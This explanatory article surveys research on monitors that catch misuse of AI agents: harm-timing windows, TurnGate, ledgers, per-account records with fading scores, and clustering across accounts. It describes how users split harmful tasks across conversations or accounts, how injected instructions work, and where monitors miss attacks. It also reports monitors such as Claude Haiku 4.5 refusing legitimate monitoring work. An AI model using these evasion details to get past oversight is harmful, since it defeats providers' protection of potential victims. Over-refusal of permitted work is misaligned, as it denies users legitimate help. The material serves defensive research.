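A flag at message 25 gets the same credit as one at message 67, though the earlier flag is far more useful to the victims. At message 25 nobody has received the email, but by message 67 the employees have lost their passwords, an intruder has been inside the company's systems, and only the last step can still be prevented. This window of 44 messages is unusually long. The median is 10 for split-up tasks and 2 for injected instructions, because with injected instructions the agent usually announces the harmful action and carries it out straight away.

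The transcripts are largely simulated. For the split-up tasks, Gemma 4 wrote every agent message and every tool result, and no tools ran. It was also given the user's real goal, so the agent sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked for it. To check whether this made the harmful cases easier to detect, Pramod and colleagues had Gemma rewrite 50 of them without the goal. The AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. Other artefacts may remain. The transcripts with injected instructions begin with recorded runs of other models, mostly versions of Claude, which Gemma 4 then continued.

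The start of the window is also partly a matter of judgment. For the split-up tasks, Claude Opus 5 chose the starting message without seeing the stated goal. A second model independently labelled 40 of the transcripts and picked the same message in 27. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, and the timing results exclude those.

### Judging the agent's action or the conversation's content

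AUC, the chance that a random harmful conversation scores above a random harmless one, requires no choice of threshold. Each conversation gets the highest score that any of its messages received, and ties count as half:

AUC = P(S_harmful > S_harmless) + ½ P(S_harmful = S_harmless)

Suppose two harmful conversations score 9 and 6, and two harmless ones score 7 and 2. The harmful conversation scores higher in three of the four pairings of a harmful conversation with a harmless one, so the AUC is 0.75. Because only each conversation's highest score counts, a monitor gets the same AUC whether that score comes at the first message or the last.

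These are the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The second and third columns each use the threshold that gives the best result with at most 10% false positives.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, split-up tasks | Caught at any time | First flag inside the harm window | AUC, injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message: is this action harmful? | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
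| Whole conversation: what do the tasks add up to? | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
| Whole conversation: is the latest action harmful? | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
| Quotes extracted from the conversation: is the agent's behaviour suspicious? | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |
| Requests and tool results: is there a harmful goal? (Chen and colleagues' simplest version) | 0.945 | 94% | 14% | 0.511 |
| The same instructions, asked about the agent's latest action | 0.911 | 94% | 34% | 0.852 |

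Whether the monitor judges the content or the agent's actions barely affects the AUC on split-up tasks, but it matters a great deal on injected instructions. All of those conversations contain a malicious instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that looks for malicious content therefore finds it in both harmful and harmless conversations. The monitor that assessed what the tasks add up to gave 63% of the harmless conversations the highest possible score. A monitor has to judge the agent's behaviour because only that distinguishes the two groups.

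The last two rows of the table come close to isolating this effect. Their instructions are nearly the same, but in the last row the monitor also sees the agent's messages and judges the latest one. The AUC on injected instructions rises from 0.511 to 0.852, and from 0.617 to 0.987 on the larger Qwen model.

The comparison somewhat understates how well monitors that judge content would work in real traffic. Most harmless conversations there contain no injected instructions, so a monitor that can detect such instructions would easily separate those conversations from harmful ones, though it still couldn't determine whether the agent had obeyed an injected instruction.

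### Why the flags come early

Even the best monitor raised its first flag inside the harm window for only half of the split-up tasks. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, and late flags never exceeded 3% for the monitors whose timing Pramod and colleagues reported in detail.

Some of this is due to the scoring method. The window for a timely flag always opens at an agent message, but a monitor that scores every message often flags the user's request just before it, which counts as too early. When Pramod and colleagues counted only flags on the agent's messages, the rate of timely flags rose from 17% to 41% for the monitor that judges the combined effect of the tasks.

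Most of the other early flags were on preparatory steps. Of the 21 that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 were on steps such as drafting a phishing message or looking up a target, which the labels deliberately place before the window. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one had no basis. The low timing figures therefore overstate how readily the monitors raise unfounded flags.

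The results also depend on the threshold. Lowering it never reduces the number of harmful tasks caught, but it makes the first flag come earlier, and if the threshold is too low, some flags come before the window. The percentages in the table come from thresholds chosen using the test results, which a provider can't do. When Pramod and colleagues set the threshold beforehand, using separate harmless conversations, timely flags fell from 43% to 21% for the monitor that read everything and judged the latest action, and from 50% to 38% for the one that extracted quotes.

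### Stopping early or waiting

An early flag on a harmful task may not be a mistake. The victims of the phishing attack would certainly prefer a flag at message 14 to one at message 67, because sent emails and copied data can't be recalled. A monitor that lets an early sign pass also may not get a better one. The user can take the draft and send it from an ordinary mailbox, where the provider can't see it. The harm window doesn't account for this, because it counts only harm that the agent itself carries out.

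A monitor might wait because some people have legitimate reasons to ask for phishing emails. A company's security trainer might have an agent draft one for a staff exercise, and at message 14 that conversation could look the same as the attacker's. The difference is visible by the time the attacker's agent logs in with an employee's password. If the monitor can reliably stop the agent before it sends anything, waiting from message 14 to message 25 does little harm and avoids interrupting the trainer.

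The copied conversations in which the agent refuses are a harder test than a 10% limit on false positives, because few ordinary tasks look like the first half of an attack. When the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful, monitors that judged actions had usually already flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations. The monitor that judged what the tasks add up to flagged 82% to 99% on most models. It scored the refusal at 8 or 9 out of 10, apparently because a refusal that mentions fraud confirms that the conversation is about fraud.

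Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives, since the agent does no harm. That is right if a flag stops the agent, but a refused request is still evidence when the purpose is to find users who misuse agents. So it makes sense to use a monitor of the agent's actions to decide when to stop it, and a monitor of the user's requests to pick out conversations for closer review.

Interruptions of legitimate work are already common. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from mainstream agent safety monitors were triggered by safe activity. Those monitors detect unsafe agent behaviour in general, so the figures may differ for misuse. If a provider halts the agent at every alarm, roughly half of the halts could be unnecessary, and the share would be higher where misuse is rarer than in the test.

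### Checking each reply before the user sees it

Shen and colleagues treat the choice between stopping and waiting as an optimisation problem. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation and the reply the model is about to give, then passes or blocks that reply. The right moment to block is t\*, the first turn at which the conversation, including that reply, would give a capable person enough information to achieve the harmful goal. For a harmless conversation, t\* is infinite, so any block is wrong.

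This definition covers the user who leaves with the draft. It depends on the model's answers as well as the user's questions. The same questions may be safe if the model answers in generalities and harmful if it fills in the details, so a monitor that reads only the questions can't tell these cases apart.

Training rewards the monitor for letting harmless conversations finish and for blocking exactly at t\*. It penalises blocking a harmless conversation, blocking too late and, less heavily, blocking too early. In one version of the scoring, an early block at turn η earns a credit of η/t\*, so a block at turn 3 of an attack that succeeds at turn 6 earns half credit. A provider can change these weights depending on whether it cares more about missing attacks or interrupting users.

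Shen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on attacks with t\* marked and on harmless conversations about similar subjects. They generated 8,000 conversations of each kind and held some back for testing.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful: blocked at t\* | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked late or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential monitor (GPT-5.2), reads only the user's requests | 35% | 29% | 30% | 41% |
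| GPT-5.2 without special training, also reads the replies | 17% | 14% | 7% | 79% |
| Qwen, trained only on whether whole conversations are harmful | 39% | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| TurnGate | 17% | 41% | 41% | 18% |

TurnGate does best overall. Reading the replies can't fully explain this, because GPT-5.2 read them too and missed most of the attacks. Training on the exact turn seems to matter more, since the model trained only on whole conversations blocked most attacks too early and blocked more than a third of the harmless conversations.

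The training doesn't transfer fully to new subjects. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% for a version trained on cybersecurity. Persistent attackers also get through. When an AI attacker could change its approach after each block, it succeeded in 26% of cases after one round of five attempts and in about two thirds after five rounds. A provider that ends the conversation at a block but lets the user start again immediately allows these repeated attempts.

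TurnGate was made for chat, where the harm comes from the information a user gets. For an agent, a monitor would also have to check whether the next tool call does damage by itself, which the harm window captures. An agent provider probably needs both tests, because a user can misuse an agent to get harmful information or to take harmful actions.

### Condensing long conversations

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation becomes less reliable as the conversation grows. *Classifier Context Rot* warns that monitors may miss more dangerous actions in long transcripts than tests on short ones suggest. Agents routinely produce long transcripts, and the steps of a split-up task can be scattered among hours of other work.

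Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, measured a related problem. They took transcripts in which an agent reads a user's emails and repays the user's debts to friends, and padded them with harmless searches to more than 50,000 tokens. In the harmful versions the agent broke a rule, for instance by splitting one prohibited transfer into several smaller ones. The monitor scored each transcript from 1 to 5. They then compared the average scores:

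Δ = mean score of harmful transcripts − mean score of harmless transcripts

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Δ shrank to about zero in the longest transcripts because the monitor treated everything as suspicious, which didn't help detect misuse. Some monitors refused to do the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess the split transfers in every transcript under 40,000 tokens, often because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering.

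Their remedy uses two models. The first reads the full transcript and writes a ledger, a neutral list of relevant facts such as who received how much. The second reads only the ledger and judges whether the agent broke a rule. With this method, Δ stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation even in the longest transcripts, and the refusals stopped. But the ledger can leave out context that would reveal a violation. Three modest payments may look unremarkable without that context, and the second model sometimes scored the split transfers too low for this reason.

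The comparison gives the ledger an advantage, because Yang and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each kind of violation. These specified which facts the first model should collect, while the ordinary monitor had only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. A provider rarely knows beforehand which harmful task a user has split up. The harm in this test also came from the agent itself, so the result may not apply when a user directs the agent to cause harm.

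Pramod and colleagues' quote-extracting monitor is a fairer test of the same idea. One model picks out at least five quotes that bear on whether the agent's behaviour is suspicious, without being told what kind of harm to expect. A second model sees only those quotes and the user's first message. With Gemma, this monitor timed its flags on split-up tasks better than any other, though it makes two model calls for every agent message. With the larger Qwen model, it did worse than two of the monitors that judged the latest action directly, so the advantage may depend on how well the model selects the evidence.

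## Keeping a record of one account across conversations

A stateful monitor needs some record of earlier conversations to connect the ticket tout's three requests when each comes in a new conversation. A busy account soon produces more text than a language model can read at once, so it makes sense to keep something smaller than the full set of messages, though every smaller record leaves out some information.

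| What the provider keeps | What this might be for the tout | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Past flags | One flag, on the checkout script | Everything that no monitor flagged |
| A risk score | 0.3 | Which requests raised it |
| The most suspicious messages | The requests about the checkout form and the email addresses | Messages that look innocent by themselves |
| A list of what the user has obtained | Page watcher, form filler, address manager | What the user wanted them for |
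| Short summaries | A sentence or two on each conversation | Details that the summary left out |
| Usage patterns | Bursts of activity just before tickets go on sale | What the user asked for |

### How much a record helps

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. The attacker has two models. A weak one runs on the attacker's own computer without safeguards but can't do the harmful task. A strong one, run by a provider, can do the task but refuses. The attacker uses the weak model to split the task into innocent-looking questions, sends them to the strong model, and uses the weak model to combine the answers. The provider never sees the goal or the finished result.

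They measure what the attacker gains as uplift, where r is the share of harmful tasks completed correctly:

Δ = r(attack using the strong model) − r(weak model alone)

This only works with questions that the weak model can't answer and the strong model won't. To find some, they went through four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions from WMDP, an existing dataset on hazardous knowledge, to make them more dangerous.
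2. They kept the questions on which several strong models agreed, using agreement as a stand-in for a correct answer.
3. Of these, they kept the ones that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused.
4. They then dropped any that weak models could answer, keeping those with wrong answers in at least four of five runs.

About 1% of several thousand candidate questions were kept, which left 50 on biology. The same process produced 15 on cybersecurity. When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and got 1.3% right. With the questions split up, the attacker got 50.6% right. Guessing among four options would give about 25%.

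The harmless prompts in the detection test were also pieces of split-up questions, but from the original WMDP, whose questions models answer without refusing. Llama Guard 3, classifying one prompt at a time, reached an AUC of only 0.60 on this test, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the AUCs to 0.76 and 0.89.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues scored every prompt from an account, kept the 30 most suspicious out of as many as 400, and had a language model read those together. A monitor that read only the last 30 prompts would miss harmful ones once enough ordinary requests had followed them. Reading the selected prompts together raised the AUC from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller Llama Guard. Today's models would probably gain more, since the benefit seems to depend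 on how well the model can connect the prompts.

Precision was still poor. When one in 100 of an attacker's prompts was harmful and the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of cases, precision was 1.5% for single prompts and 13% with the record. When one in 4,000 was harmful, it was close to zero for single prompts and 17% with the record. Precision with the record therefore did not fall as harmful prompts became rarer, but more than four in five flags were still wrong. (The paper calls these error figures false-positive rates, but they are one minus precision.) The improvement may also look larger than it is, because the single-prompt figures seem to count prompts while the figures with the record count users.

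Magnet, the system that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a list of what the user has obtained. Experts first break each kind of attack down into the components it needs. After every session, a language model reads the agent's outputs and marks which components they contain, giving a list of ones and zeros, vⱼ. The account's record V has a one wherever any session had one:

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

The monitor flags the account when V contains a large enough fraction of the components for any attack. Repeated requests and harmless sessions add nothing, so they can't dilute the record. On 336 test scenarios, the alternatives compared as follows:

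| Monitor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Reads the account's 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% |

Most of the gain comes from having a record at all. The type of record matters more when an account contains many near-copies of one suspicious message. With 25 copies, recall fell from 73% to 66% for Magnet. It fell from 59% to 43% for the monitor that keeps 20 messages, because the copies took up places in its record. Recall varied irregularly with fewer copies, so differences of a few points mean little. A provider could also remove near-duplicates before choosing which messages to keep.

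Magnet can find only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts. The test covered two, phishing and incendiary devices. Magnet would miss the ticket bot unless someone had already listed its parts.

### Adding up the scores

Security teams looking for break-ins have long had to combine weak signals about one account. Corll notes that the security company Splunk sells a system that adds every anomaly to an account's risk score instead of averaging them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a more careful version on simulated company logs. The logs covered employees and machines, not users of AI agents, but an AI provider could use the same arithmetic.

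Each new signal has a weight w between 0 and 1 and updates the account's risk r:

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

If the signals were independent and w were the chance that a signal is real, r would be the chance that at least one signal is real. A signal with weight 0.4 followed by one with weight 0.5 gives r = 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is Canale's threshold for an alert. r never exceeds 1, however many signals arrive.

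The weight depends on how rare the signal is. If a detection rule gives a score s and fires f times a day across the company, the weight is w = s / (1 + f/10). A score of 0.8 from a rule that fires ten times a day counts as 0.4. From a rule that fires 150 times a day, the same score counts as 0.05. If analysts could tolerate ten false positives a day, the system found 49% of attacks with this formula, compared with 10% with one that discounted common signals less.

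However, signals from one account are rarely independent. A developer who tests a shop's checkout form every Friday may set off the same false alarm each time, and the tenth alarm adds almost no information to the first. Canale tested a version of the system that learned which rules each account triggers during harmless work and ignored those. It found 63% of attacks within the same budget, but recall fell by about two thirds on types of attack that the tuning had not covered. It might be safer for a provider to give a repeated flag less weight after a reviewer has cleared it than to ignore it.

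### Letting old evidence fade

As in a long conversation, a total that only grows will eventually flag anyone. Old evidence can also be out of date, because people abandon plans. A half-life deals with both. With h as the half-life and d as the days since the last update, a simple version is:

S ← S × 2^(−d/h) + new score

Suppose the monitor flags an account when S reaches 1. These invented users show what a half-life of 30 days does.

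| User | Scores | Highest S without fading | Highest S with fading | S 60 days after the last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tout in a hurry | 0.4 on three consecutive days | 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.29 |
| Patient tout | 0.4 three times, 60 days apart | 1.2 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Web developer | 0.1 every week for a year | 5.2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Someone having a bad week | 0.2 every day for seven days | 1.4 | 1.31 | 0.33 |

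The monitor flags all four users if older scores don't fade. Fading stops it from flagging the developer, but also makes it miss the patient tout. No half-life works for every user, because the monitor's only information is the size and timing of the scores.

Canale used a half-life of six hours. Lengthening it from 1 hour to 24 raised false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day and lowered recall from 56% to 33%. A longer memory would normally catch more attacks, so these recall figures presumably count only attacks found within the limit on false positives, where additional false alarms crowd out real ones. The best half-life for an AI provider is probably much longer, because a user can spread a project over weeks, but too long a memory is likely to cause similar problems.

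Heavy use can bring honest people close to triggering an alarm even over a short period. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on catching users who try to copy a model by questioning it, simulated several kinds of heavy but honest user. The simulation produced no false alarms, but users preparing for an exam with rapid questions about definitions came close, with a 95th-percentile suspicion score of 0.57 against an alarm threshold of 0.6.

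Isak and Dressman take the opposite approach and keep every component permanently. There is good reason to do this, since a script that someone obtained last year still works today, even if the anger they felt then may have passed. I therefore expect a mixed system to work best, in which suspicion about intent fades within weeks but the list of what the user has obtained lasts much longer.

 

### Summarising an account's history

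Adding up scores works only if some of the scores are above zero. In click fraud, someone uses machines to click on adverts so that a website collects money from the advertisers. An agent that opens a page, clicks an advert and closes the page has done nothing suspicious, since a software tester might ask for the same thing. If every click scores zero, the total for 300 clicks is also zero. The harm is visible only to someone who knows what the sessions have in common.

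Anthropic faced this problem when it let Claude operate computers in October 2024. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described the company's solution:

1. A language model summarises each interaction. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, and the summary takes a few hundred. It records what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language used.
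2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the account. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The model also assigns a level of harm, using definitions and examples in its instructions. The level determines which reports go to people.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Confirmed misuse can lead to a warning or a ban.

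The report on the click fraudster might describe 300 short sessions in two days, each with one click on an advert, all on the same few websites. A report on a tester would more likely describe one website, repeated checks of what happened after the click, and a list of bugs. The reviewer can use the citations to check either report without reading every session.

The summaries can also reveal harms that nobody listed beforehand, which Magnet can't do. The instructions tell the model to flag anything overtly harmful, even if it matches none of the examples. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions did not specifically cover. A separate Anthropic system, Clio, clusters activity across many accounts.

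Anthropic's staff compared a sample of interaction summaries with the originals and rated 96% of the summaries as at least mostly accurate and 98% as at least mostly complete. At that rate, about 12 summaries in 300 would have more serious errors. Those errors would hardly matter for detecting click fraud, where the evidence is repetition, but they could matter if the only step that reveals the misuse is in one of those 12 summaries.

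Reviewers found the account reports highly reliable. Sumers and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of the harm levels against human judgement, but published neither figure. Recall would be especially hard to measure if reviewers read the original messages only after a worrying report, because they wouldn't find misuse that the reports missed. Apart from the activity of known testers, the most harmful activity the researchers found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, so there were few serious cases to test the system on.

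In an outside test, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*) gave agents 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, in an isolated environment. Nine models served as agents and four as monitors. The paper reports the monitors' average accuracy as 77%, but this figure is recall, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Recall ranged from 58% to 87% depending on the agent and the monitor. The same monitors caught 83% to 100% of ordinary harmful prompts, such as requests for fake news. Computer commands are harder to judge because an action like copying a folder of photos could be a backup or a theft.

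Hierarchical summarization improved the results by "up to 13%". Tian and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, and they show the gain for only one agent, Claude 4 Sonnet. Without summaries, the stronger of the two monitors caught 40 of the 52 tasks. A gain of 13 percentage points would bring this to about 47, and a relative gain of 13% would bring it to about 45. The numbers are small, and the models are now old. The result supports using summaries to make sense of a long series of actions, but the researchers scored each task separately, so they didn't test summaries on an account's history.

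### Notes that change the model's answers

A record can also affect how the model responds to a user, without anyone flagging the account. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. Suppose someone writes about wanting to hurt a former colleague, and two days later asks in a new conversation when an office closes. The question would seem ordinary without a note about the first conversation.

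A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and only in rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI keeps notes for "a limited time" but does not specify how many days. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and may then try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer. The notes are not meant to personalise answers in general.

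OpenAI tested this on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a relative improvement of 52% could mean going from 50% to 76% or from 10% to 15%.

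In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken note can affect answers in unrelated conversations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. This suggests the notes don't make ordinary conversations worse, but the comparison doesn't measure how the model treats someone whose note is wrong.

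OpenAI has since extended the idea. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced in October that when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more careful with information that people could misuse. OpenAI may also explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where they would be more relevant to the misuse of agents. More cautious answers seem a reasonable response to weak evidence, because a misjudged user loses some detail but keeps the account.

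### Shared accounts, new jobs and bad weeks

The tests on AI users included few of the honest people a record is most likely to misjudge. Isak and Dressman took their harmless cases from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. In the test by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, harmless users had only harmless prompts, whereas real accounts are more mixed.

When several people share an account, the monitor combines their requests. Suppose again that one honest user in ten asks for any given part of the ticket bot, and that the requests are independent. The chance that an account with n honest users includes requests for all three parts is (1 − 0.9ⁿ)³. That is 0.1% for one person, about 7% for a household of five and about 68% for an office of 20, so a monitor that flags complete sets would flag most offices of that size.

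If a business supplies a separate identifier for each user, that solves this problem. Otherwise, the provider could split the account's history by device or subject before adding anything up. But if it splits too readily, it will treat a tout with a phone and a laptop as two users, each with an incomplete record. A model that reads summaries of the conversations may notice that an account seems to be shared by a cook, a student and a web developer, which can't be seen from a risk score.

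An honest user's behaviour can change suddenly when they start a new job. For example, a web developer who starts training staff to recognise scams will begin asking for phishing emails. A monitor that compares users with their own past behaviour would detect this change, but a change is weak evidence of misuse. In Canale's simulated company of 200 people, detectors that looked for new or unusual behaviour raised 317 false alarms a day when used alone. When limited to ten a day, they found only 7% of the attacks.

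A user's old job can also cause a false alarm, especially if the record is permanent. Someone who used to build fake-review detectors may have obtained dozens of fake reviews as examples. If they later open a restaurant and have an agent post replies to customers, the record contains both the reviews and the means to post them. Before treating the set as complete, a monitor should check whether the replies use material from the fake reviews. If they have nothing in common, the two entries shouldn't count together.

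Fading the score helps most when someone has a single bad week. The week still raises a flag, as the table of invented users shows, and perhaps it should, since nobody can know at the time that it will pass. But it no longer counts against the person a year later. Fading works less well for someone who has such a week every four months. With a half-life of 30 days, only a sixteenth of the score remains by the next one, so the monitor scores each one almost as if it were the first. Keeping the date of each episode for longer than its score would let a reviewer notice the repetition.

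A provider can test for all three problems using histories it already considers harmless. It can merge several people's histories into one account, join the first half of one person's history to the second half of another's, or insert a week of angry messages into an otherwise quiet year. The share of these accounts that the monitor flags is its false-positive rate for the people most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

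## Linking activity across accounts

A record of one account is little use if the ticket tout opens a new account for every request. Each record then contains one item, such as a script that watches a web page, and many honest users have the same record. A monitor that scores each session from its text alone has the same problem. However good it is, it gives the tout and an honest developer the same score if they send the same text.

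In the earlier example, a request for one piece of the ticket bot was much weaker evidence than requests for all three. When the three requests come from separate accounts, a standard monitor has only the weak evidence for each account. If it flagged accounts on that evidence alone, it would also flag the one in ten honest users who ask for the same piece.

Brown and colleagues measured the loss with difficult exercises from Cybench, a collection of security challenges in which an agent must break into a practice system. They spread the work over separate accounts so no single conversation contained the overall goal. An open model that solved none of the exercises alone solved 37% to 40% when it could hand out pieces of the work to GPT-5.2.

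A standard monitor caught only about a fifth of these spread-out attacks, but nearly every attack that was split up within one conversation. The spread-out attacks could also take more than twice as many actions before the monitor detected them. It typically caught the single-conversation attacks while the agent was still gaining access, whereas the spread-out ones could run almost to completion.

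### Finding requests that belong together

The remedy depends on the assumption that the pieces of a split-up task tend to resemble one another because they serve one goal. They may concern the same website, for example, or the same kind of work. Each piece may look harmless, but a monitor that can find similar requests from other accounts can read them together.

The monitor measures how similar two requests are by multiplying the numbers in the same position in their embeddings, a and b, and adding the products. This sum is written ⟨a, b⟩. The embeddings are scaled to length one, so the highest possible similarity is 1. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but these examples use two. If the request for a page watcher is (0.8, 0.6) and the request for a form filler is (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A request for a birthday poem at (−0.6, 0.8) has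 a similarity of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 with the page watcher.

A cluster is a group of requests whose embeddings lie close together, and its centroid is roughly their average. Brown and colleagues' online stateful monitor keeps a set of clusters that covers all users and updates it as requests arrive. For each new request xₜ, it works as follows:

1. A standard monitor reads the request with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score sₜ between 0 and 1.
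2. An embedding model turns the same text into an embedding eₜ.
3. The monitor compares eₜ with the centroids c₁, …, c_M of the M existing clusters and picks the closest: j\* = arg maxⱼ ⟨eₜ, cⱼ⟩. If even the closest is less similar than a set limit, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins cluster j\*, and the centroid shifts slightly towards it.
4. The cluster keeps a list of suspicious entries, sorted by score and without exact duplicates. The new request goes into that list.
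5. The monitor adds up the k highest scores in the list. A review requires this sum to pass a limit and at least k earlier entries to score above a minimum, so one alarming message can't trigger it.
6. In a review, a language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier entries, and either allows or refuses the request.

A request that scores high on its own, but not high enough to be refused outright, also goes to the language model for review. All other requests go through without review.

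Under its instructions, the reviewing model must first establish whether the evidence comes from one session or several, and it should give more weight to steps that fit together across sessions than to repetition within one. It must not refuse merely because a text mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions. It must treat everything in the entries as data and never follow instructions that appear there.

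A refusal stops only the current request. The user keeps any answers already obtained through other accounts, so a review at the last piece of a task prevents much less than a review at the second.

### What each comparison costs

The clusters are there mainly for speed. Suppose a provider has N earlier conversations and embeddings of d numbers each. Comparing a new request with every earlier conversation takes on the order of dN multiplications. Clustering all of them afresh, as Anthropic's Clio does for occasional analysis, takes on the order of dN² if the method compares every pair. Comparing the request with M centroids takes only dM. Brown and colleagues give the cost of one request as

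Tₜ = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qₜC

The O(1) term is the standard monitor's computation, which doesn't depend on the number of clusters. M log M is the computation for sorting the clusters by similarity. C is the computation for a review by the language model, and qₜ is 1 if the request gets a review and 0 otherwise.

In an invented but plausible example, a system has a million earlier conversations grouped into 5,000 clusters, with embeddings of 1,000 numbers. Comparing a new request with every cluster takes about 5 million multiplications, instead of the billion needed to compare it with every conversation. Sorting the clusters adds a negligible 60,000 or so steps. Clustering everything again would take around 10¹⁵ operations. Memory use also grows in proportion to the number of clusters.

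The review is by far the most expensive and slowest step for any request that gets one, so the share of requests with qₜ = 1 largely determines the total cost and delay. A provider can lower that share by raising the limit on the sum, but reviews then happen later.

### Five weak scores that add up

Suppose the standard monitor refuses a request only if its score is at least 0.7. The stateful monitor adds up the five highest scores in a cluster and starts a review if the sum is at least 2 and each of the five is at least 0.3. A request joins a cluster if its similarity to the cluster's centroid is at least 0.6. The tout uses five accounts, and a concertgoer with no connection to the tout asks about the same concert hall.

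| Account | Request | Similarity to centroid | Score | Sum of the five highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tout 1 | Watch the hall's ticket page for changes | starts the cluster | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Tout 2 | Fill in the hall's checkout form | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Tout 3 | Match a list of email addresses to orders at the hall | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Concertgoer | Find out when tickets go on sale | 0.74 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
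| Tout 4 | Retry an order when the hall's site is busy | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| Tout 5 | Keep a table of completed orders | 0.66 | 0.40 | 2.15 |

No single request scores near 0.7, but the sixth raises the sum of the five highest scores to 2.15, so the language model reads the five suspicious requests together. The concertgoer's question is no longer among those five. Because the monitor sums only the highest scores, ordinary questions about a popular subject can't push a cluster over the limit just by being numerous.

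The method could fail if the requests were less alike. All five in the example mention the same hall. If the third had been a general question about sorting email addresses, it might have been clustered with office workers' mailing lists, and the sum would have reached only 1.70. Magnet's list of components avoids this problem because the components don't need to resemble one another.

A review can also be mistaken. For example, five developers working for five different concert halls might produce similar scores in a single cluster. The sum of the scores only triggers the review, in which the language model has to assess whether the requests amount to one plan.

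### Results in simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid 50 of their spread-out attacks in recordings of harmless agents that wrote code, browsed the web or handled customer service. They mixed in either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one and repeated the test five times with fresh background traffic. Both the standard and the stateful monitor used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, so the difference in their results comes from the stored evidence.

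| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, lower thresholds | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100, lower thresholds | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows are the most useful for a provider. To catch 85% of the campaigns, the standard monitor has to refuse something in more than twice as many harmless conversations. At the stricter setting, the gain is about 11 percentage points, or five or six campaigns out of 50. Even then, about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations would include a wrongful refusal.

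The standard monitor does much better here than in the first experiment, where it caught about a fifth of such attacks. Brown and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may come from different thresholds or from the way catches are counted. One refusal is enough for a campaign to count as caught, so a long campaign gives the monitor many chances. The figure "a fifth as often" describes only one experiment, so a provider shouldn't expect its own monitor to miss four campaigns in five.

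Brown and colleagues conclude that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. In the figures above, its advantage in recall is about as large at 100 to 1 as at 10 to 1, but catching about 85% of campaigns means refusals in 4.30% of harmless conversations at 100 to 1, up from roughly 3% at 10 to 1.

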